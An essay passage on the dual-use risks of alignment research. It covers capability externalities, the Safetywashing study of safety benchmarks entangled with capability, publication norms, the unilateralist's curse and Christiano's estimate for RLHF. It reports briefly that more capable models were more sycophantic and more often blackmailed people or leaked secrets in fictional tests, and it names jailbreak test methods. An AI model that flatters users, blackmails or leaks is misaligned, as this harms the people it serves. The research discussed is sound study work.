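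The sheet does not require the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend in the main text, so a researcher can complete it without running an experiment. Hou and Green (2023) did so in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, a paper about how the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world affect one another. They wrote that their work could hasten general capabilities only as any comprehensive model of society might, by helping people to think about how technology fits in. The answer is reasonable, and a conceptual paper offers little to measure. But a team with a new training method could also complete the sheet without measurements, and a reviewer would then be relying on the team's opinion of its own work.

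### From one model to the whole field

A project's effect also depends on how quickly the rest of the field is moving. One simple picture treats knowledge about alignment and knowledge about capabilities as two fuel tanks. Most research adds to both, and disaster follows if the capabilities tank fills first. Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* models a similar race. ("FAI" stands for friendly artificial intelligence, an older name for AI that is safe and beneficial.) It uses two ratios to limit how much knowledge about building general AI a project can produce, per unit of knowledge about making AI friendly, and still do more good than harm.

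Some invented numbers show where such a limit could come from. Suppose that the whole field produces 2 units of safety knowledge and 20 units of capability knowledge each month, and that a project adds 1 unit of safety knowledge and 5 units of capability knowledge. The project saves the field half a month of safety work (1 ÷ 2) and a quarter of a month of capability work (5 ÷ 20), so safety gains a quarter of a month. In general, safety gains on capabilities if

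(safety knowledge added ÷ capability knowledge added) > (field's monthly safety knowledge ÷ field's monthly capability knowledge).

If more people were already working on safety, so that the field produced 4 units of safety knowledge a month instead of 2, the same project would save only a quarter of a month of safety work and safety would gain nothing.

This calculation assumes that one unit of knowledge is as good as another, but some discoveries are useless until somebody makes another one. Alignment researchers sometimes represent this with a game played on a technology tree, the kind of diagram that strategy video games use to show which inventions a player needs before making others. Players unlock technologies one by one, and they unlock a technology faster when they already have the ones it depends on. Some technologies at the far end of the tree are safe or dangerous forms of superintelligent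 AI. As soon as anyone unlocks one of these, the most impatient researchers start building it. The aim is to unlock a safe form before a dangerous one.

The game is hard partly because not everyone shares this aim. Some players want to discover as much as possible, others want whatever is profitable, and others head for the nearest superintelligence, safe or not. Even players who share the aim find it hard to coordinate. A technology is good if being given it would improve the chances of a safe outcome, given what people have already discovered and what the other players will do next.

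Robustness research is dual use in this sense, and whether a robustness paper is hazardous can depend on what else has been solved, which a reviewer can't learn from the paper alone. Suppose that a safe design needs robustness and a reliable way to check a system's goals, while a dangerous design needs robustness and long-range planning. If nobody is close to solving long-range planning, the paper brings the safe design nearer with little added risk. But if a company solved long-range planning last month, the same paper supplies the last missing part of the dangerous design.

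The best strategy depends on a group's strength. A group with enough people and money can work toward a safe design by the shortest route that does not pass close to a dangerous design. A weaker group has to guess where mainstream research is heading and work on whatever would make that kind of AI safer.

The game requires a map that nobody has, and players may also disagree about which technologies are dangerous. Someone who thinks present-day computers are too weak to run a dangerous superintelligence will worry less about new algorithms than someone who thinks only a good enough algorithm is missing. The game is still useful because it prompts reviewers to ask who else would want a result and what they would use it for besides alignment. It also gives reviewers a reason to worry less about results that make existing products 5% better than about results that make a new kind of system possible.

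### A worked example

To decide whether to accept a capability effect, a reviewer has to compare it with the benefit of the research. The following model does this with invented numbers. Suppose that a result would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points if developers adopted it, that the chance of adoption is 50%, and that publication brings dangerous AI forward by 0.05 months, or about a day and a half. The lost time matters because safety researchers would have used it to prepare. The change in risk is

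(months lost × risk added per month) − (chance of adoption × reduction if adopted).

The expected reduction in risk is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 points. If each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, the lost time adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 points, and the research lowers risk by 0.005 points overall. If each lost month adds 0.3 points, the lost time adds 0.015 points, and the research raises risk by 0.005 points overall. The two effects are equal when each lost month adds 0.2 points.

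Two reviewers could therefore agree about everything in the paper and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much it matters if capabilities arrive a month sooner. No experiment on the method would settle this, because it depends on how much safety researchers would achieve with the extra month and on what everyone else would do with it. A reviewer who thinks delay would mainly help a careless competitor catch up might even say that losing the month lowers the risk.

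The chance of adoption matters as much as the value of a month:

| Chance of adoption | Change in risk at 0.1 points a month | Change in risk at 0.3 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | +0.010 |
| 50% | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 75% | −0.010 | 0 |

In the model, the result speeds up dangerous AI whether or not developers adopt it for safety. That would happen if they learned something useful from the paper but ignored its safety method. If the speed-up came only from using the method, a 50% chance of adoption would halve the expected harm as well as the expected benefit. At 0.3 points a month, the expected harm would be 0.0075 points and the expected benefit 0.01, so the research would lower the risk after all. A reviewer should therefore ask whether other people could use the part of the result that improves capabilities without the part that improves safety.

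### The *Safetywashing* study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, was the main attempt to replace such guesses with data. The title refers to presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety. The paper tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They took its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which include mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. The results form a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination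 of columns on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

The single score was calculated separately for 27 base models, which have only been through pretraining, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. It captured 78.3% of the variation in benchmark results among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. One of the stronger chat models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, scored 4.85, while the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

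Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the team regarded a safety benchmark with a similar correlation as barely distinct from a capability test. They considered any correlation below 40% low.

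The table gives their results for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −49.9% |
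| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's own view) | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising tasks too hard for people to check | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Resisting misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
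| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | −31.4% |
| | Prompts written by another model (TAP) | −42.8% |
| | Computer-optimised suffixes (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | Biology | −87.5% |
| | Chemistry | −81.1% |
| | Cyberattacks | −86.0% |

(For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on a general knowledge test instead of the capability score. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.)

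The results for human preferences are the most relevant to RLHF. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Scores on both mostly rise with capability, though developers often cite them as evidence of alignment. The scores also correlate with training compute, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

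Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely track capabilities. A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show whether it is one of them. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. The researchers suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge while MACHIAVELLI tests how a model tends to behave, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. They also count GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark because its designers hoped to use it in research on supervising superhuman AI. That classification is debatable, since later researchers have used GPQA simply to measure capability.

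The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Suppose that one model answers every question with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, while another answers with 90% confidence and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, for which lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p),

where p is the proportion of correct answers at a given level of confidence. The calibration error is zero for both models, but the other part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the less accurate model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the more accurate one. Anyone who used the Brier score to compare the two would reward accuracy and call it calibration. The root-mean-square error measures only the calibration part, so its correlation with accuracy is low.

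Negative correlations have several causes. More capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so general progress was making sycophancy worse. The weapons results are negative because a model earns a high score by failing to answer questions about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking, and less capable models fail more often. Ren and colleagues are right that developers are unlikely to use this benchmark for safetywashing, because making a model more capable lowers its score. But the benchmark is no more independent of capability than ETHICS is, and a developer could get an excellent score by releasing a model too weak to answer any of the questions.

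A sample of 26 models is also small. Two unrelated rankings of 26 models would show a correlation stronger than about 40%, positive or negative, by chance roughly one time in twenty. The figures near 80% are too strong to be explained this way, but the figures for bias are too imprecise to show whether the true correlation is zero or moderate. The study also left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors in models because these areas had no well-established benchmarks, so it did not test Hendrycks and Mazeika's own example.

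### Newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are old and weak by current standards. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition on newer models. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and kept 48 after removing those that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. They tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order, and whether benchmarks that claim to measure different things rank them differently. They did not calculate a capability score.

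Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. These findings held in separate analyses of the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released afterwards. The entanglement that Ren and colleagues reported is therefore not limited to the models of early 2024.

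They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to produce similar rankings, and that a shared format predicted this better than a shared subject did. This is a reason to be careful with such correlations. In *Safetywashing*, several of the benchmarks with the highest correlations use fixed answer options, as many capability tests do, while the jailbreak tests use free responses, so some of the difference in their correlations may come from the format. Format cannot explain all of it, because MT-Bench also uses a language model to grade free responses, and its correlation with capability was still 78.7%.

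*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Models' scores on both kinds of record together had a 71% correlation with general knowledge, but the correlation was only 16% when the same answers were scored on how often each model recognised harmless records.

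Small samples misled Wang and colleagues more than once. Across seven models, two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −64%, but across 18 models the correlation was 2%. They also found that models with more general knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −44% among 21 models but −16% among 40, and they could not tell from the data whether the difference between these figures was real. They say their results are not causal.

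Differences between safety benchmarks make a single safety-capabilities ratio harder to defend. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that no single "safety ability" could summarise the results. They needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. A training method that makes a model refuse more would therefore improve the ratio on one safety benchmark and worsen it on another.

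### Benchmark correlations and the effects of a paper

Even a perfect set of correlations would not show what any particular paper caused. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but teaching a child to read does not affect their shoe size. Similarly, larger models do better on both MT-Bench and mathematics, but a method that raises MT-Bench scores may not improve a model's mathematics.

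*Safetywashing* reports that some of the best base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, beat many chat models on MT-Bench. This suggests that general capability raises scores for alignment with human preferences. Someone worried about RLHF needs evidence of the reverse, that research on human preferences raises general capability or makes it more useful to companies. Ren and colleagues did not test this, because they compared finished models that differed in size, training data and developer.

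A safety property's correlation with capability can differ from the effect of research on that property. Anomaly detection correlates with capability, yet researchers can improve it without making models more capable in general. Resistance to jailbreaks correlates negatively with capability, but a team working on it might invent a more efficient training algorithm that every developer could use to build more powerful models.

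Correlations between safety and capability scores help researchers choose which problems to work on. If safety scores in some area rise whenever models become more capable, general progress may solve the problem anyway, so Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers work on something else. The correlations also help identify which claims of progress deserve suspicion. To estimate a method's effect, researchers have to train the same model with and without it, keep the data and computation equal, and compare the results on capability tests that the method's designers did not choose. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model constant can solve the comparison problem, but say researchers often stop doing this once a benchmark becomes popular.

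A test with and without the method measures its capabilities externality. Turning that into a capability effect takes more assumptions. Suppose that the method lets developers reach the same score with a fraction 1/k of the computation, and that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty. The method is then worth

ln k ÷ ln 3 years

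of ordinary progress. A method that saves 10% of the computation has k = 1 ÷ 0.9, which gives about 0.096 years, or 35 days. That would be its effect on timing if every leading developer adopted it at once, if computation were all that held them back, and if nobody would otherwise have found an equal saving. The real effect would probably be smaller, although a saving in computation also lets companies with less money build models that they could not have afforded before.

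By the same formula, the 0.05 months by which the paper in the worked example was assumed to bring dangerous AI forward corresponds to saving less than 0.5% of the computation. Differences between two training runs of the same model could easily hide a saving that small, so a team that tested its method carefully and found no externality could not rule it out. At 0.3 points of risk a month, such a saving would still be enough to make the research harmful. A 10% saving is much easier to detect, and a reviewer can reasonably ask a team with a new training method to look for one before it publishes.

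## Responsibility for what others do with a finding

Anyone who judges research by its capability effect holds researchers answerable for what other people build. Take the team that has found a better way to train models on human preferences. The case against publishing its method has four premises:

1. If the team publishes, other people will use the method to build more capable AI sooner, and this will raise the risk of a catastrophe.
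2. People are responsible for harm that they foresee, even if they do not intend it and it comes about through someone else's choices.
3. Nobody else would have published the method at about the same time.
4. The team's contribution is large enough to matter.

If all four premises are true, the team should keep the method to itself unless the benefits of publishing justify the added risk. A content principle needs none of these premises, because it judges only what the team does. Measurements and forecasts are relevant to the first premise, but someone who accepts every forecast can still reject one of the others.

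### Foreseen and intended harm

The team wants models that do what people intend. It foresees that companies will use the method to build better products, but it does not aim to speed up AI development. Many philosophers think the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it matters. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people condemn the first pilot but not the second.

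The traditional doctrine of double effect requires more than good intentions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for acting must be serious enough to justify the harm. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people must accept some burden or risk themselves to keep the harm small. The requirement that the act be acceptable in itself resembles a content principle. But the team still has to forecast the harm to judge whether its reason for acting is serious enough.

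It is also unclear whether the speed-up is only a side effect. Suppose the team expects companies to adopt its method because it makes chatbots sell better. The commercial appeal is then part of the plan for making AI safer, and the extra sales pay for larger models. One reviewer could say that the team is using faster AI development as a means, and another that it is using only the sales. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution. Experiments by Knobe also suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A reviewer who already dislikes the research may therefore conclude that the team intended the harm.

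Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, asks whether the doctrine is relevant to dual-use research, as several writers assume it is. One reason for doubt is that the second pilot's own bombs kill the civilians, whereas the team's method causes harm only if a company decides to build something dangerous with it. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, approaches such cases in terms of responsibility and complicity. Kuhlau argues, in a dissertation described on The Ethics Blog, that researchers have a moral responsibility for dual-use work. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, objects that asking only what researchers meant to do overlooks the harms that arise as their work circulates and others repurpose it.

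Another person's choice does not remove the researcher's responsibility. A chemist who posts a simple recipe for nerve gas has done wrong, even though the poisoner who follows it has done worse. But it also matters how much the researcher could foresee. Forge, writing in Philosophy Now, would like scientists to refuse all weapons research, yet he does not judge the inventors of radar or the atomic bomb harshly. He thinks it was not clear in the 1930s and 1940s how far work done for one purpose could serve another. AI researchers today cannot claim the same ignorance about dual use in general, though they may still have no idea what a particular result will lead to.

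Intention matters more for blaming people than for deciding what to allow. In the earlier worked example, the lost time added 0.015 percentage points of risk and the research removed 0.01. If foreseen harm counted for half as much as intended harm, the 0.015 would be counted as 0.0075 and the research would seem acceptable, even though it would still raise the net risk by 0.005 points. Such a discount might be fair to the researchers, but it would not help a funder who wants to reduce the risk.

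Responsibility for other people's choices can also extend very far. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes how a pure safety finding could do harm. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In its scenario, researchers show that AI companies need another safeguard. Without a law requiring it, only cautious companies adopt it, and the extra testing slows them down. Reckless companies carry on, attract more investment and take the lead. The essay concedes that even the worst companies might adopt some of the safeguards, or that customers might prefer safer products.

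If the essay is right, the finding makes the world more dangerous without making any model more capable. Blaming the researchers for this would be odd, since the reckless companies could have listened to them. The essay recommends more spending on policy work, preferably without cutting research budgets.

### The replacement argument

Defenders of a harmful trade often say that somebody else would do it anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, as saying in 2002 that if Britain stopped selling arms, another country would supply them. The article argues that even moral theories concerned only with consequences cannot justify this defence. Taliaferro (2017) is more sympathetic, suggesting that if nobody can prevent an injury, who brings it about may be an open question for a utilitarian.

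People who judge research by its capability effect have to side with Taliaferro, because that effect is defined as the difference from what would have happened otherwise. Someone who thinks building a certain kind of machine is wrong in itself can reject the defence, since other people's willingness to do wrong is no excuse. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, considers similar objections to taking a lucrative but morally controversial job to give the money away. Some concern the harm the job does, and others the worker's integrity.

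Even if a rival would have found the method, publishing it early can speed up AI by freeing the rival to work on something else. The gap between the two dates doesn't include this effect. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that a person who takes over a job usually leaves another one, which somebody else then fills, and so on. Similarly, if the team drops its project and a rival completes it two months later, the rival's other work is delayed unless another laboratory takes it up.

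A team that dismisses the harm from its research because the discovery was inevitable should apply the same replacement argument to the benefit. If a rival would have published the method two months later, the team can claim credit for only two months of improved safety.

In 2023 an alignment researcher tried to estimate how replaceable such work is. There were perhaps 300,000 people working on AI and only about 300 on alignment, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, so it might seem outlandish to think that one alignment paper could speed up the field. He answered in three steps:

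- Alignment researchers had already done so with RLHF. They worked on it for the sake of alignment before people seeking profit got to it.
- The relevant crowd is much smaller than the whole field. The 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper on the subject would amount to a fiftieth of that subfield.
- Many of those 50 papers offered tricks for making present-day models harder to fool. Someone who expects superintelligent AI will study the kind of robustness that matters for building it. He guessed that this cuts the effective crowd to about ten.

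One researcher's decision to stop causes less delay when more people do the same work. In a simple model, N researchers each produce one equally useful result per year. If one stops, the others need an extra 1/(N − 1) years to produce what all N would have produced in a year. That is about 40 days for ten researchers, about a week for 50, and less than two minutes for 300,000.

The step from 50 to ten is a guess about which papers matter, and it could be wrong in either direction. Counting one conference in one year leaves out papers published elsewhere and everything that companies keep secret, and including them would raise the total. The model also doesn't account for others working harder to fill the gap. But the argument still refutes the claim that a field of 300,000 people makes any single paper harmless, because few of those people would have written that paper.

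### Small contributions

A finding that nobody else would have made might still speed up AI by only an hour. Some alignment researchers object even to that, because they think the overall risk depends on many small influences and that it is bad to help capabilities more than alignment by any amount. They apply this to ideas that are already public, since drawing attention to an idea can spread it further. They would rather researchers shared their ideas only with trusted colleagues, or with nobody, than published them where companies can read them.

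Their reasons are that many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that aligning it is harder and so needs more time. They add that almost no work helps only alignment, because a few changes would usually turn a plan for an aligned system into a plan for an unaligned one.

The arithmetic gives them some support. If each month lost adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, each hour lost adds about 0.0003 points, or three chances in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of more than 20,000 lives, so anyone who believes these figures can't consider an hour negligible.

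But a paper that saves safety researchers an hour more than it saves everybody else does as much good as one with the opposite effect does harm. Whether a paper does more good than harm depends on whether it helps safety more than capabilities, which is harder to tell when the effect is small. A researcher who is unsure whether her paper will shift the balance by an hour toward safety or toward capabilities has little reason to withhold it.

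Other researchers reply that people who are not trying to advance capabilities can mostly ignore such effects. Thousands of people are working hard to improve model training, and most of their ideas fail, so someone with a different goal is unlikely to succeed by accident. Even if she has a good idea, companies will probably ignore it until somebody shows by experiment that it works, and if she runs that experiment herself, she is no longer advancing capabilities by accident.

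A critic of this reply compared AI with nuclear physics, where discoveries by people who were not working on weapons led to weapons. Another critic predicted that interpretability tools good enough to help much with alignment would be just as useful for improving a model. The reply is most convincing for work that never tries to make a model perform better. It does not apply to the team working on human preferences, whose experiments are meant to show that its models perform better with the same number of ratings.

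A norm that everyone follows can affect capabilities progress much more than one researcher's decision. In a debate about publishing interpretability work, one participant doubted that a well-known writer on AI had accounted for even 0.1% of capabilities progress. Another replied that almost no individual does, but that publication norms could change the speed of progress by something like 10%. A researcher can therefore be right that her own paper hardly matters and still have reason to follow a good norm. Whether a norm against publishing is good depends on what would be lost by following it.

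### The costs of caution

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that fear of speeding up AI was paralysing the people most worried about it. They were avoiding jobs at AI companies, keeping alignment results to themselves and staying away from promising topics. According to the essay, this caution will probably slow AI only slightly, because people who see no danger will carry on.

MIRI went further than most in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Staff worried that even talking to other alignment researchers could spread a useful way of thinking that might eventually reach OpenAI. The essay quotes an insider who later thought that MIRI had too little evidence for this worry and should have shared more.

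Secrecy probably hurts safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, that the two groups are equally able, and that secrecy would halve the pace of safety research. Even if every safety researcher moved to capabilities research, it would speed up by only about 10%. This comparison fails if safety researchers are unusually good at finding things that companies want, and people who favour secrecy cite RLHF as an example of such a finding.

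Safety researchers also depend more on criticism than people who develop training methods, who can check whether a new method reduces a model's errors. A researcher with a theory of how models might learn to deceive their trainers often has no such test, so she needs other people to look for mistakes. If she shows the theory to nobody, she may spend years on an error that someone else would have spotted quickly. Interpretability software similarly improves when many people use it, report problems and fix them.

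Concern about how others will use a finding can harm the researchers themselves. A student who cannot publish may not be able to finish a doctorate. An experienced interpretability researcher wrote that newcomers without a mentor are often very stressed about advancing capabilities, even though a first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a breakthrough. He advised them to focus on learning.

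Withdrawal also affects which experts people listen to later. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* points out that public warnings about AI carry weight because leading AI researchers have signed them. If everyone worried about the risk had left the field, the remaining experts would tell governments proposing a pause that there was no need for one.

A commenter on the essay agreed that these costs are real but objected to blanket policies in either direction. He argued that people will have to discover some ideas on the way to general AI. He keeps those to himself until someone else publishes them, then discusses them freely. He publishes other work when he thinks the benefits are greater, and finds these decisions stressful because he never learns whether he was right. The essay's author replied that fear distorts such case-by-case judgements, because frightened people doubt uncertain benefits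 but believe in uncertain harms. If so, careful researchers will withhold too much. Releasing too much becomes likely when several people can each release the same thing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that four teams have independently made the same discovery, and that releasing it would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. The teams estimate the value of release at −2.1, −1.3, −0.9 and +0.3, so the average of their estimates is exactly right. Three teams keep quiet, but the fourth publishes, so the most optimistic team decides for all four.

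Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations like this one. In their model everybody wants what is best for the world, and nobody is biased towards release. If each person has a probability p of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, the probability that at least one of N people releases it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

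They assume that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so p is about 16% for a release with a value of −1.

| Teams able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Bostrom and colleagues offer the physicist Rotblat as a possible historical example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. Others had probably made the same discovery and may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

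One remedy is for each person to require a higher estimated value before releasing a finding. If the true values of possible releases follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four people do best when each acts only on an estimate above 1. The chance that any of them releases something worth −1 then falls from 50% to about 9%. A discovery worth +1 would still be released about 94% of the time, because only one of the four needs an estimate above 1.

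They also suggest that people share their reasoning, accept a majority vote or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. Sharing the reasoning does not always help, because it may contain the dangerous information. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines the following year at a conference at Asilomar, California.

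The curse works in reverse when any one person can block something. If each member of a four-person committee has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides. With the same errors, the committee would block a discovery worth +1 about half the time.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that a norm of conformity would slow progress. Much of what people now admire began with someone defying the majority, as Semmelweis did when he told his fellow doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that such a norm would have improved history. They reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them in the right direction, and that scientists today win prizes for originality. A commenter on the objecting essay proposed a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", under which people form their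 own opinions but act on the group's.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often contain the problem. A chemist can safely be too optimistic about a new malaria drug because years of trials will reveal its side effects. He considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. AI research papers don't go through comparable trials after they are posted online.

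### Classifying one's own work

Researchers who classify their own work are in this position whenever several teams have the same result. The curse has little effect under a clearly worded content principle. If the rule forbids training a model to deceive people, all four teams will probably agree about whether they have broken it, and so would ten. If the wording is vague, the team with the most lenient reading goes ahead. The MIRI draft's phrase "materially advance toward ASI" would have this effect if each laboratory interpreted it alone.

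Clear rules do not prevent mistakes that everyone shares. If a rule fails to cover better preference learning, all four teams will publish without hesitation.

Estimates of capability effects vary much more, because researchers disagree about who will use a result, how soon others would have found it and how much a lost month matters. Even if researchers as a group judge these effects correctly, the team that releases a dangerous result will tend to be one that underestimated its effect. A team that finds its own work harmless should therefore ask why others with the same result have not published it. If they are still writing it up, their silence is not evidence of danger, and the team can argue that someone else would have released the result anyway. The team loses that argument if the others decided against publishing, and their decision is also evidence that the work is dangerous.

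A vote among the teams that have the result would help, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the voters may be unrepresentative. Some people could have made the discovery but stopped working towards it because they thought it too dangerous, so the vote would leave out the people most worried about it.

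## Harmless-looking research that advances capabilities

To make AI safer, alignment researchers have asked people which of two answers they prefer, studied how a model recalls a name, and had software agents train a model to be more honest. Each kind of work may also bring more capable AI closer. A reviewer who looks for objectionable content will find nothing wrong with the first two, and the third sounds like an excellent idea.

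### How RLHF works and why companies want it

A language model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it, but it may also add four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF makes good answers more likely in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
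2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers usually assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

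1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and three points makes it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without more human work. Developers normally add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because otherwise the model may learn to produce answers that score highly but that people would dislike.

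Companies like RLHF because it can train a model towards any quality that raters recognise. Writing thousands of sample replies to teach a chatbot to stay polite under provocation takes a lot of work, but a rater can see in seconds which of two replies is ruder. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying offensive things. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

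*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how much difference post-training makes. It compares four small models before and after their developers' own post-training, which follows pretraining and can include RLHF. The weighted average score on seven tests, ranging from school mathematics to health advice, rose from 7.5% to 51.1%. Part of the gain comes from format, since the models without post-training reached 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples. The rest comes from RLHF together with other methods, such as training a model to imitate written answers.

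### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in an early 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In his view, the simplest plausible alignment strategies have people evaluate what a model does and train it accordingly. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical, so they took little interest in the deeper problems, such as what to do when people cannot tell whether a model's work is good. He wanted to get the basic method working so that others could start on those problems.

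He makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He thinks he accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

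Christiano gives several reasons for thinking the effect was small: imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF at the time, safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He adds that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, so they would have invested less at first and then caught up abruptly. He thinks this catch-up would cancel most of the benefit of delay, because most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. A commenter replied that it would be better if people still chose not to rush once they realised what the models could do.

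Christiano's main critic thought that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but then learned that the critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting internal spending by large technology companies. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree. They still disagreed about how much the extra money had sped up AI progress.

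| Estimate by | What the estimate covers | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
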